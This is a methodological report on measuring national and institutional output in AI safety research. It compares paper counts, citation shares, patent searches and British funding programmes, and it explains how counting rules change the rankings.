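Growth within the newest edition is better evidence, and it favours China. From 2019 to 2024, Chinese safety articles grew by 365% and American ones by 66%. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and China about 2,100, and China would have passed the United States in 2025. Actual growth is uneven, so that date could be a year or two earlier or later. The United States can therefore be well ahead over six years but roughly level with China in the latest one. The six-year total is more useful for judging who built the field, and the annual figure for deciding where to look for collaborators next year.

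### Testing the AI Index reversal

In Stanford HAI's count of responsible AI conference papers, the United States led China by 788 to 322 in 2024, but China led by 812 to 394 in 2025. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing overall. That lead can't explain the reversal, because China already published far more AI papers than the United States in 2024 and for years before.

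A sudden jump in a statistic often comes from a change in how it was collected, so the earlier edition is worth checking. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts 669 American and 268 Chinese safety papers for 2024. The next year's edition gives 788 and 322 for the same year, increases of 18% and 20%, although the total stayed at 1,278. Neither edition's notes on method give a rule for assigning papers to countries.

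The revision appears to have filled in missing affiliations. In the older edition, the ten leading countries had 1,333 credits for 2024, or 1.04 per paper. Adding the extra American and Chinese papers raises that to 1.18, almost the same as the 1.19 for 2025. If so, the newer edition attributes papers the same way in both years, and a change of method between them did not cause the reversal.

Stanford HAI changed how it selects papers. For the older edition, people checked every paper that matched a keyword. For the newer edition, a language model did part of this work, according to the method notes. The totals for 2019 to 2024 are identical in both editions, so the staff probably kept their old selection for those years and used the new procedure only for 2025. That would mean the method changed in the same year as the reversal.

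The break seems too small to have caused the American loss, though. If the language model had been much stricter or looser than the human checkers, the share of papers selected at each conference would have changed sharply. At ICLR it was 7.6% in both years, and at ICML and NeurIPS it fell by a point or less. Only AAAI's share changed a lot, falling from 13.4% to 8%, which could explain part of the American loss if many of the missing papers were American.

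The count of American responsible AI papers fell by half between 2024 and 2025, which is hard to believe as a change in research output. Over the same period, accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 38%, and responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose by 19%. Among other Western countries, Canada went from 55 papers to 54, Germany from 80 to 68 and the United Kingdom from 67 to 103. These 2024 figures come from the Stanford HAI edition that probably undercounted, so the real changes are likely somewhat worse, but none is close to a halving.

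Swapped country labels would explain the 2025 figures well. The true counts would then be 812 American papers and 394 Chinese ones, up 3% and 22% from 788 and 322 the year before. The world map in the 2026 edition is some evidence against this. Its top band for 2019 to 2025 ends at 3,900 papers, but the United States already had 3,158 by the end of 2024, and another 812 would bring it to 3,970. An error in drawing the bar chart is therefore unlikely. The published figures don't rule out an error in the underlying data, which would have affected both the chart and the map.

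There are also reasons to think that China really did move ahead. ETO's growth rates suggest that it would overtake the United States at about this time. Counts also rose in Singapore, from 39 papers to 112, and in Hong Kong, from 46 to 98. By some readers' count, mainland China and Hong Kong together had more than half of the papers accepted at one large AI conference in 2026. China probably matched or passed the United States in yearly output around 2025. The two-to-one margin is less certain, and it would be better to repeat it only with a caveat until another year's data is available.

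The American share of papers fell from 62% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Anyone with the list of papers could check this in a few hours by taking a random sample of 100 papers from each year and reading the affiliations on the first page of each. The margin of error on each share would be about ten percentage points, which is small enough to confirm or refute a drop of this size.

Stanford HAI notes that the United States is still ahead over the whole period. Adding the 2025 counts to the older edition's totals gives about 3,550 American papers and 1,900 Chinese ones since 2019.

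### What citations add

In a count of papers, a forgotten workshop paper counts the same as a founding result. Citations, or references from later papers, give some idea of which work other researchers used. ETO reports the average number of citations per article and lists countries by how many articles they have in the most cited tenth of the field, which contains about 5,500 articles. The last column below is a country's number of articles in that tenth divided by its total number of articles. Eight countries appear in both of ETO's lists.

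| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in the most cited tenth | Share of the country's articles in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
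| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |

American articles average 35% more citations than Chinese ones, but the two countries' articles are almost equally likely to be in the most cited tenth. This is probably mainly because China's articles are newer and have had less time to collect citations. Assuming steady growth, about 55% of China's articles date from 2023 or 2024, against 40% of America's. ETO picks the most cited tenth separately for each publication year, so articles compete only with others of the same age, and most of the American advantage disappears.

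ETO concludes that America's advantage in AI safety research holds among highly cited papers. For 2018 to 2023, American authors appeared on 44% of the most cited articles and Chinese authors on 18%. The United States leads China by about two and a half to one in all safety articles and by slightly less in the most cited ones. Both countries have a larger share of the most cited articles than of all articles, while Europe has 18% of all articles and 17% of the most cited.

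Both countries can gain share at once because many of the less cited articles have no recorded country. In the newest ETO data, the ten leading countries account for at most 57% of all safety articles, but a similar sum for the most cited tenth is 74%. Databases seem to have better records for well-known papers, so missing affiliations distort comparisons among those papers less. This is a good reason to look at citations even if one distrusts them as a measure of quality.

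Averages also depend heavily on a few famous papers. American articles in the most cited tenth average 235 citations each and account for about two-thirds of all citations to American safety articles. One very popular paper can noticeably raise a small country's average, which is a reason to prefer the share of articles in the top tenth.

Citation counts also depend on the size of a topic. Hundreds of later papers might cite a paper on interpretability, but hardly any might cite one on controlling a hostile model. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations when AI articles in general averaged 16, and the variation within safety is likely to be just as wide. A country that works mostly on popular topics will therefore have more citations than one that works mostly on neglected topics, whatever the quality of the work. The usual remedy is to divide each paper's citations by the average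 for papers on the same topic from the same year. This requires reliable topic labels, and the average is unstable for topics with few papers.

Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country, because they know the authors or read the same journals. Suppose countries X and Y each have 100 older safety papers of equal quality, and this year X publishes 400 new papers and Y publishes 100. Each new paper cites ten of the older ones. With no national preference, every older paper would receive 25 citations. If researchers instead give seven of their ten citations to papers from their own country, X's older papers receive 31 each and Y's receive 19. X's work then looks much more influential only because X has more researchers to cite it.

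Dropping domestic citations overcorrects. X's papers would then have three citations each and Y's would have twelve, because only Y's 100 new papers can cite X's from abroad, while X's 400 can cite Y's. A fair comparison divides foreign citations by the number of foreign papers that could have made them, which gives three citations per 100 foreign papers for both countries. In safety research, the bias from counting domestic citations probably helped the United States when it had most of the researchers, and it will increasingly help China as Chinese output grows.

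Collaboration may explain some of the highest citation scores. Australia has the best citation record of the eight countries in the table. Singapore isn't among ETO's top ten for all safety articles but is seventh for highly cited ones, with 165, so at least 17% of its articles are in the most cited tenth. Both countries may do excellent work, but with whole counting, a much-cited paper by a large American team with one author in Singapore counts fully for Singapore. Only a fractional count of cited papers could show how much such papers raise the scores.

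### Share of the world's papers and safety share

Reports on this subject often print a country's safety share near its share of the world's safety papers. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages with the country's safety papers as the numerator.

In the *Global Index for AI Safety*, the countries with the highest share of AI papers on safety are Singapore (9.1%), Saudi Arabia (8.3%) and the United Arab Emirates (7.7%). None of them is a large producer of papers. Saudi Arabia's share comes from 217 safety papers out of about 2,600 on AI.

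Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* misreports this. It describes the kingdom as "contributing 8.3 percent of all related research published globally" and repeats the claim under the headline. The article lists this among the factors to which Saudi Arabia attributed its ranking, so the mistake may have started in an official statement.

Saudi Arabia's true share of world output is about 0.7%, or 217 of roughly 33,000 safety papers. The article's figure of 8.3% is about twelve times too high. It would require around 2,750 safety papers, more than the total number of AI papers that the index implies for the country.

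A reader without access to the index could still have caught the error by checking ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024. Germany ranks third in the world there with 5% of safety articles, and Japan ranks tenth with 2%. An 8.3% share would put Saudi Arabia third, ahead of Germany and the United Kingdom, but it isn't in the top ten.

Safety shares can mislead even when they are reported correctly. They are unstable for countries that publish few papers. The gap between Saudi Arabia's 8.3% and the Emirates' 7.7% amounts to about 16 Saudi papers, so a few labelling mistakes could reverse the order. A false positive rate of 1% adds nearly a percentage point to every country's share, which matters far more for a country at 2% than for one at 9%. Shares also can't be compared across datasets that define safety differently. ETO's broad classifier puts the United States at about 4.5% and China at 1.5%,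 but Singapore's 9.1% comes from a different database and definition, so it doesn't show that Singapore gives safety twice the priority the United States does.

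## Crediting institutions and companies

After assigning papers to countries, an analyst can credit the universities, companies and institutes that produced them. Many safety papers have authors at several organisations, so the ranking depends on which of them get credit for a shared paper.

### Leading a paper or being named on it

ETO applies whole counting to organisations in the same way as to countries. Other analysts credit only the organisation that led the work, or count fractionally.

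Take a paper with ten authors: five at the University of Toronto, including the lead author, four at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

| Rule | University of Toronto | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation named | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leading organisation only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Split by author | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) marks a paper in its reference list as industry research if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. The paper in the example would not be marked, because companies employ exactly half of its authors.

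The conference tracker described earlier counts papers under two of these rules. When each paper is credited only to its leading organisation, MATS comes first with 48 safety papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. When a paper is credited to every organisation with an affiliated author, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. Google DeepMind led only 39% of those 107 papers, because staff at the big laboratories often co-author or mentor work led elsewhere.

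MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. In early 2025 it supported about 80 fellows and 40 mentors through a ten-week research phase. MATS ranks high in the tracker partly because of how the tracker's makers assigned papers to organisations. They searched the first page and acknowledgements of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

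That choice followed a looser rule for non-corporate groups. A company got credit for a paper only if its own authors led it, but a fellowship could get credit from an acknowledgement alone, and Mila got credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. Google DeepMind appears on another 65 papers that it didn't lead, and it would have come first if the looser rule had credited it with seven of them.

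The makers also estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, or around five papers for each of the top three. Only two papers separate MATS from Mila, so their order is uncertain. Google DeepMind's lead of 33 papers in the count by any affiliation is much more certain. The misses probably lowered the counts for fellowships more than for companies, because company staff list their employer on the first page, while acknowledgments of a mentor may appear deep in an appendix.

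### Why universities top one list and safety groups the other

Universities dominate ETO's newer table of institutions, which covers 2019 to 2024.

| Organisation | Country | Safety articles | Articles in the most cited tenth | Share of its articles in that tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | United States | 646 | 126 | 20% |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 | 25% |
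| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 | 17% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | United States | 452 | 86 | 19% |
| Stanford University | United States | 445 | 93 | 21% |
| University of California, Berkeley | United States | 412 | 87 | 21% |
| Google | United States | 363 | 119 | 33% |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | United States | 358 | – | – |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | – | – |
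| Microsoft | United States | 326 | 86 | 26% |

Tsinghua has more articles among the most cited 10% than any other organisation, but Carnegie Mellon's articles in that group average 366 citations, compared with 163 for Tsinghua's. A third of Google's articles are in the group, the highest share in the table.

OpenAI and Anthropic rank second and third in the tracker's count by any affiliation but are not among ETO's ten leading companies. Those ten include IBM, Amazon, Tencent and the German engineering firm Bosch. Baidu is tenth, with 76 articles.

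The two lists differ for several reasons of method. ETO's broader definition and database bring in work from many university departments, while the tracker's narrower definition favours problems that the big laboratories and fellowships work on. The tracker's makers also looked only for organisations on their own list. About 1,700 of the papers they searched had no verified link to any listed organisation, and most of those probably came from universities. Listing every affiliation on the tracker's papers would show how much of the difference comes from its list of organisations and how much from its definition.

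ETO's ranking changed a great deal between editions. In ETO's blog post on 2018 to 2023, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles, Tsinghua was fifth, and the rest of the top ten were American. Among highly cited articles, Carnegie Mellon came first, and Oxford and the Chinese Academy of Sciences entered the top ten. The newer table shifts the period by only one year, but in its count of all articles Google falls to seventh and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rises from outside the top ten to third.

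A change in how ETO groups organisations could explain these shifts, which one year of new papers is unlikely to have caused. ETO links affiliations, where it can, to the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public list of research organisations. ROR has separate records for Google in different countries. Splitting Google into national branches would lower its count, and merging the many institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences would raise the academy's. This is a guess, but it would account for counts moving in both directions.

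The unit of counting matters even without such a change. ETO lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences as one organisation but lists Berkeley separately from the other University of California campuses. An analyst can make the units more consistent by using ROR's parent and child links, which connect a laboratory or campus to the body it belongs to. ROR (2023) reported covering nearly 105,000 organisations. The level the analyst chooses should be the same for every country.

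### Rankings based on a list of known safety groups

A fixed list of safety organisations covers a smaller share of the field each year. Organisations and funders dedicated to safety produced or funded 56% of the tracker's safety papers in 2019 (5 of 9) and 16% in 2026 (150 of 954). Their share fell because papers from everyone else rose from 4 to 804. The 2026 figures leave out 45 of the tracker's 999 papers because its makers could not retrieve their text.

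Counting only papers from listed groups can badly distort a country comparison. Suppose that 120 of the 150 papers from listed groups in 2026 were American and 6 were Chinese, and that American researchers wrote 25% of the other 804 papers and Chinese researchers 40%. The United States would lead 20 to 1 among the listed groups, but each country would have about 34% of all 954 papers. These splits are invented, but the effect is general.

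| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from listed groups | 120 | 6 |
| Other safety papers | 201 | 322 |
| All safety papers | 321 | 328 |

Counting only the listed groups would give the United States a lead of 20 to 1 over China in a year when the two countries were level. Such a list is likely to contain more American and British groups, because organisations that call themselves safety organisations are more common in those countries. In China, much of the comparable work probably comes from general universities, which the list would leave out.

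A list of known groups dedicated to AI safety is useful to someone who wants to fund, join or track them. For a national ranking, it is better to select papers by content and then identify the organisations behind them.

### Work that never becomes a paper

Laboratories also publish safety research as reports, blog posts, forum posts and code. A system card, a document they release with a new model, describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and can contain more safety testing than most papers. Some work, especially at companies and in the military, stays private and is missing from ETO's data.

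Safety researchers rely on informal publication more than most. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from laboratory websites to their collection because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts before peer review, if it is reviewed at all. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of research agendas, covers a wider range of work but uses only public information. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work but says it mostly failed, capturing work that was already developed enough for a paper.

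*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to include company publications. It compares five American-owned AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword search and a language model picked out 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

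One study's main database, OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, contained no Anthropic papers. The researchers therefore collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites, including research blog posts. They left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper. They didn't do the same for Meta, so they say their sample probably understates corporate research.

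Strauss and colleagues split credit for each paper among its authors. This reduced the universities' safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255, so the ratio between them fell from about 2:1 to 1.7:1. When an author listed several employers, they gave the author's whole share to one of the eleven tracked organisations if possible. In a country comparison, a similar rule would credit a researcher with posts at Stanford and a Beijing university entirely to the United States if only Stanford was tracked.

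How companies compare with universities depends on whether one counts papers or citations. Google DeepMind was the only company to publish more safety papers than any of the universities, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each far ahead of all of them in citations. Safety research made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

Even this dataset has large gaps. It seems to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research from 17,709 to about 30,700. One missing record can matter that much when an organisation has only 64 papers, so an analyst should check by hand that the dataset includes each small laboratory's most cited work.

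Strauss and colleagues also found signs that organisations published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was steepest at Google DeepMind. The researchers think the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons and putting more effort into its Gemini products. Their sample has no Chinese organisations, so it can't show whether Chinese companies also published less. If those companies didn't, paper counts now understate American safety research relative to China's by more than they used to.

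It is better to count papers, reports and posts separately for a fixed set of organisations, and to remove posts that duplicate papers. A combined count would give a long system card and a two-page forum post the same weight. Code should also be counted separately. For example, a fellow from the summer 2024 cohort of MATS co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, and those tools would not appear in a paper count unless someone also wrote a paper about them.

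Preprints are now easier to include because COMET (2026), an open dataset, covers author affiliations for all papers on the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2025. A language model extracted the affiliations from the papers themselves, which should recover many that authors never entered in the metadata, and the dataset matches them to ROR. An analyst would still need to decide which preprints are safety research.

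### Which country a company belongs to

Google DeepMind could be credited to the United Kingdom, where it has its headquarters, or to the United States, where its owner is based. According to Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, created it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, which began in London in 2010, with Google Brain, a research group inside Google. Google DeepMind therefore includes people who never worked for the original London company.

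The accounts of DeepMind, the British company, support treating it as either British or American. In 2024 it had no branches outside the United Kingdom, but it earned £1,325 million from research and development for other companies in its American group. Its parent, Google LLC, had promised it financial support for at least another year.

Published comparisons disagree on which country to credit for Google DeepMind's work. Zeng's group lists the lab as British. Stanford HAI's count of notable AI models includes DeepMind's work under Google, and credits Google with 12 models in 2025 but the United Kingdom with only one. Under its stated rule, a model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. London researchers have worked on many of Google's models, so the single British model suggests that the count mostly follows the company's home country. Epoch AI, which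 supplies the data, records the countries associated with each developer and labels developers tied to several countries "Multinational".

The country credited for a paper can depend on how an author writes their affiliation. ROR's *Google (United Kingdom)* record lists London as the location and Google (United States) as the parent. OpenAlex's *Institutions and Raw Affiliation String Parsing* describes an algorithm that matches messy affiliation text to institutions, each with a ROR entry. If two colleagues in the same London office write "Google, London" and "Google", the algorithm may match the first to the British record and the second to the American one.

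China's count also depends on how American-owned labs are credited. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats Microsoft Research Asia as a Chinese institute, separate from the rest of Microsoft Research. That lab published the most joint company–university papers at leading AI conferences from 2011 to 2017, and again in 2023. Counting by ownership would move Microsoft's share of those papers to the United States.

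Fellowships raise a different problem because they support researchers without owning the places where they work. MATS held its summer 2024 research phase in Berkeley. If a fellow then finished their paper at a university in Warsaw, the tracker's rule could credit the American fellowship, while ETO's would credit whichever affiliation the fellow put on the paper. Both rules are reasonable for their own purposes, but an analyst who mixes them will count some research as American in one table and Polish in another.

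### Reporting place of work and ownership together

A country ranking should have two columns, one by place of work and one by ownership, with the same papers and fractional credit in both.

The place-of-work column should divide each paper equally among its authors and give each share to the country of the office or university listed on the paper. If the paper lists positions in two countries for one author, that author's share should be split between them. If it gives a company name but no location, the share should go in an "unknown" row, because assigning it to the country of the company's headquarters would turn part of the column into a count by ownership.

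The ownership column should assign each company's share of the credit to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Universities, public institutes and independent non-profits stay in the country where they are located. Headquarters should be used instead of the place of legal registration because Alibaba and Tencent both have holding companies registered in the Cayman Islands. Fellowships belong in neither column, so the credit should go to the fellow's place of work, with the fellowship listed separately as support.

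The example below has 100 papers' worth of credit.

| Where the authors work | Credit | Country by place of work | Country by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| American universities and companies in the United States | 40 | United States | United States |
| London laboratory with an American owner | 12 | United Kingdom | United States |
| Other British organisations | 10 | United Kingdom | United Kingdom |
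| Beijing laboratory with an American owner | 8 | China | United States |
| Other Chinese organisations | 30 | China | China |

Crediting research by place of work gives the United States 40, China 38 and the United Kingdom 22. Crediting the same research by ownership gives the United States 60, China 30 and the United Kingdom 10, so the American lead over China grows from 2 to 30.

A government that wants to know how many safety researchers it could consult or train students with needs the first column. The second is more useful for judging which country's companies decide what to study and whether to publish it. Anyone who uses only one column in a headline should state which, and should report any large gap between the two in a separate sentence.

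Finding a laboratory's owner is mostly routine. ROR's parent links cover many research laboratories, and the UN Statistics Division's *GGR User Guide* (2022) describes a register that links the affiliates of multinational companies to their parents and gives a country for each entity. The register isn't meant to identify the ultimate parent of a joint venture, because the contracts are often private. Credit for a joint venture's laboratory should go in a separate row unless the partners disclose who controls it.

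## Using patents and funding data

Paper counts leave out work that companies turn into products, and they don't show who paid for the research. Patent and funding records fill some of these gaps. Patents are close to useless for ranking countries on AI safety. Funding data are more informative, but the largest sums are probably spent by companies on their own safety teams, and companies keep those figures private.

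### What a patent count measures

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, typically for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. The right applies only in the territory of the office that granted it, so a company that wants protection in America, China and Europe has to apply in all three. Most databases therefore group the documents for one invention into a "patent family" and count families.

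Even the world total for AI patents is uncertain. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 granted in 2024, while the data firm IFI Claims counts 107,279 granted in 2025, according to Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). Comparing the two figures implies an 18% fall, but IFI Claims reports an 83% rise over three years. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from the UN's patent agency, WIPO, counts more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025, which probably includes many applications that no office has approved. The count also depends on how AI patents are defined. Four ways of identifying them put their share of all American patents in 2019 at anywhere from 3% to 17%, and only 1.37% of the patents appear in all four sets.

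Analysts must also choose how to assign patents to countries. ETO credits each patent family to the country where the inventor first applied. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* warns that this measures where people file patents, not who owns them, since about half of the applications in the United States come from abroad. Thomas and Murdick (2020), in *Patents and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the rule on 7,335 machine learning applications. The country of first filing matched the owner's country in 85% of cases and the first inventor's country in 81%. The American statistics agency NCSES instead divides each family among its inventors' countries and ignores families with no granted patent.

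If an American company employs two inventors in Beijing and one in Seattle, and files their invention first in the United States, ETO's rule credits the whole patent family to the United States. The NCSES rule credits two-thirds of it to China, but only once a patent office grants the patent.

Patent counts also reflect local incentives. Chinese companies can get subsidies and tax breaks for filing, and some critics say this has produced a flood of weak applications. In 2017, Chinese examiners granted 26% of domestic applications and 68% of foreign ones. By 2019 the overall rate was 45%, compared with just over 50% in the United States. Thomas and Murdick advise against dismissing Chinese patents. Universities and state-owned enterprises also hold a larger share of AI patents in China than in the United States, where large private companies dominate. The same safety method might therefore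 lead to a paper and a patent at a Chinese university but only a paper at an American one.

In the 2026 AI Index, which country leads in general AI patents depends on the measure. China has about six times as many grants as the United States, but American patents receive over half of all citations from later AI patents. About 19% of American AI patents have never been cited, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. As with papers, inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, so part of the American advantage is home bias. Cross-border citations should help separate home bias from the rest of that advantage, but the evidence conflicts. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones much less often, while other patent data show that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than American inventors do on Chinese work.

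### Searching for safety patents

None of those figures isolates safety. The *Global Index for AI Safety* tries to, with safety patents as one of its 12 dimensions. Zeng's group searched WIPO's open data for the phrases "AI Safety" and "AI Security". For papers, the group used a longer set of keywords and a language model, but it describes no such check for patents in its method notes. Publications and patents are the only two dimensions in the index's research pillar, so if they have equal weight, the results of the two-phrase patent search count as much as roughly 33,000 papers.

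Searching patents for phrases such as "AI safety" or "AI security" has low recall and low precision. Patent lawyers tend to describe what an invention does and seldom name its research field, so a filter that protects a chatbot from malicious prompts might appear as "a method for classifying adversarial inputs" and not match. "AI security" would also match a burglar alarm with an AI camera, and "AI safety" would match software that spots construction workers without helmets, although both use AI to make something else safe.

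ETO sorts AI patents by technique, function and industry, and has no category for making AI itself safe. It does have a security category, but Thomas and Murdick's example of a patent in it is an AI system for encrypting communications. The AI safety page in ETO's Research Almanac has a section called "Patents and industry", but its company table ranks firms by safety articles, not patents.

Searching for a specific topic works better, but the choice of topic can determine which country appears to lead. PatSnap's *Explainable AI Patent Landscape 2026* (2026), from a company that sells patent data, finds 5,644 patent families on explainable AI and names India as the leading place to file. India had only 0.4% of all AI patents granted in 2024. The largest filers include universities and firms that hold patents mainly to enforce them. A country's lead in explainable AI patents may therefore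 show very little about how well people there can explain AI models.

The clearest safety-related patents cover security products. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, lists 14 patents on defending language models against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and data leaks. It lists another five on model integrity, including detecting backdoors, and two on detecting attacks on running systems. This work overlaps with the "safeguards" and "adversarial robustness" areas of safety research.

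An analyst who needs a patent figure could search for these functions by name, read a sample from each country to estimate precision, and count only patent families filed in at least two countries. ETO treats filing in several countries as a sign of value, because the extra cost makes sense only for inventions worth protecting in several markets. The analyst should label the result "AI security products", since it would cover almost nothing else.

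### Why safety researchers rarely patent

The first obstacle is legal. American patent law treats algorithms and mathematical relationships as abstract ideas, and since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to earn a patent. An applicant has to tie the method to a practical use. A speech recogniser that controls a car might pass, but a new way of training a model to be honest, or a mathematical argument that a type of oversight will work, is much harder to patent. China's utility model, a cheaper and less rigorous type of patent, requires a physical shape and structure, which rules out software.

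An invention must also be new when the inventor applies for a patent. Safety researchers often publish quickly as preprints or blog posts, which can make their work ineligible. Most of them probably don't mind, because a patent mainly stops other people from using an invention, and a researcher who has found a better test for deception usually wants every developer to run it. An evaluation is also often a service or a set of results, with no product to sell.

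Some developers would rather keep their work secret than publish or patent it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, wrote in the call for one part of its safety programme that "most patentable inventions" should more likely become trade secrets. Patent data can't include trade secrets or classified work.

Time lags would make the counts misleading even if researchers did patent their work. Most patent offices keep applications confidential for 18 months, and applicants in China can wait up to three years to request examination. Our World in Data's *Annual patent applications related to artificial intelligence* (2026), which uses ETO's data, therefore still ended in 2021 after its April 2026 update. Only 66 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker date from 2021 or earlier, so a patent series with the same end date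 would miss nearly the whole period of the field's growth.

### Whose money, and how much of it is real

Funding comes from governments, philanthropic foundations and companies. An analyst should report the three separately, because a government grant is evidence of national policy, while a foundation's grant reflects the views of a few donors who may live in another country. The analyst also has to distinguish between the amount a funder has announced, the amount it has awarded to named recipients and the amount it has spent. The differences can be large, as two British programmes show.

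The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 as a fund of over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of this to OpenAI but gives no amounts for the other backers, which include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The £27 million is therefore not a measure of British government spending. The technology news site DIGIT reported at the launch that the support would include up to £5 million in cloud computing credits rather than cash, and an analyst would need to check whether the £27 million includes them.

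The Alignment Project's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and averaged about £450,000 each. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports over 800 applications from 42 countries, so roughly one in 13 succeeded. That success rate may be better evidence of unmet demand than the total awarded. In February the government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* web page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Estimates of British funding made in the spring are therefore too high if they included the second round.

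ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme kept its £59 million budget but changed its purpose. The original plan included £18 million for one non-profit to develop machine learning methods for AI systems with provable safety guarantees, but ARIA cancelled that award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director attributed the cancellation to the speed of progress in the most advanced AI. ARIA also dropped a planned second phase on uses such as energy networks and clinical trials. Since May 2026, the programme has concentrated on tools that let AI agents produce software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and on applying them to cybersecurity. A 2026 funding call, advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building such software.

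It is debatable whether the new work is still AI safety research. A broad definition would include proofs that software is correct, since they could limit the damage from a misbehaving AI system. A narrow definition that excludes ordinary cybersecurity might leave out most of the new work. The £59 million headline figure doesn't show the change.

### The main British programmes

The four programmes below have safety or security of AI as a stated purpose.

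| Programme | Funder | Headline amount | What happened to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AI Security Institute with companies, foundations and other governments | Over £27 million | Awarded to 60 projects in February 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | £18 million award cancelled in a change of direction; cybersecurity focus since May 2026 |
| Challenge Fund | AI Security Institute | £5 million | Grants of up to £200,000 |
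| Systemic Safety Grants | AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million (implied) | 20 projects, each with up to £200,000 |

The UK government says the Challenge Fund supports research on problems such as misuse and the failure of critical systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the Systemic Safety Grants, announced at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, fund work on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI-related disruption.

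The headline amounts add up to about £95 million. That total would be a poor estimate of what Britain spends on AI safety because it combines amounts from several years, includes money from OpenAI and foreign governments, and counts every systemic grant at the maximum amount. Excluding Safeguarded AI because it doesn't fit the definition of AI safety would cut the total to £36 million. A better figure would add up the payments each programme made in one financial year, subtract contributions from abroad, and list Safeguarded AI separately.

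The table also does not show that Britain leads other countries. It includes Canadian and Australian public money only as part of a British fund, and both governments may pay for other work at home. Countries without a programme that has "safety" in its name may fund such work from general budgets for AI, cybersecurity or computer science. The fairest method is to apply the one used for papers to the public descriptions of all AI grants in each country. Comparing named programmes alone favours governments that brand and publicise their funds.

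### A grant that crosses a border

A grant can count toward the country that pays or the country where the research takes place, and safety funding often crosses borders. ARIA, for example, has funded a project led from Tallinn University of Technology, so British public money pays for research in Estonia.

Suppose an American foundation announces a grant of $6 million over three years to a research group at a British university. In the first year the group spends $1.5 million, of which $300,000 goes to a partner in Canada.

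| What the analyst counts | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced grant, by who pays | $6.0 million | – | – |
| First-year spending, by who pays | $1.5 million | – | – |
| First-year spending, by place of work | – | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |

Each row is correct, but analysts often mix them. For example, they may copy $6 million from the foundation's website into the American total and the same $6 million from the university's website into the British one. The combined figure is then $12 million in a year when the group spent $1.5 million. An analyst can avoid this by recording every grant once, with separate columns for the payer's country, the recipient's country and the year of payment.

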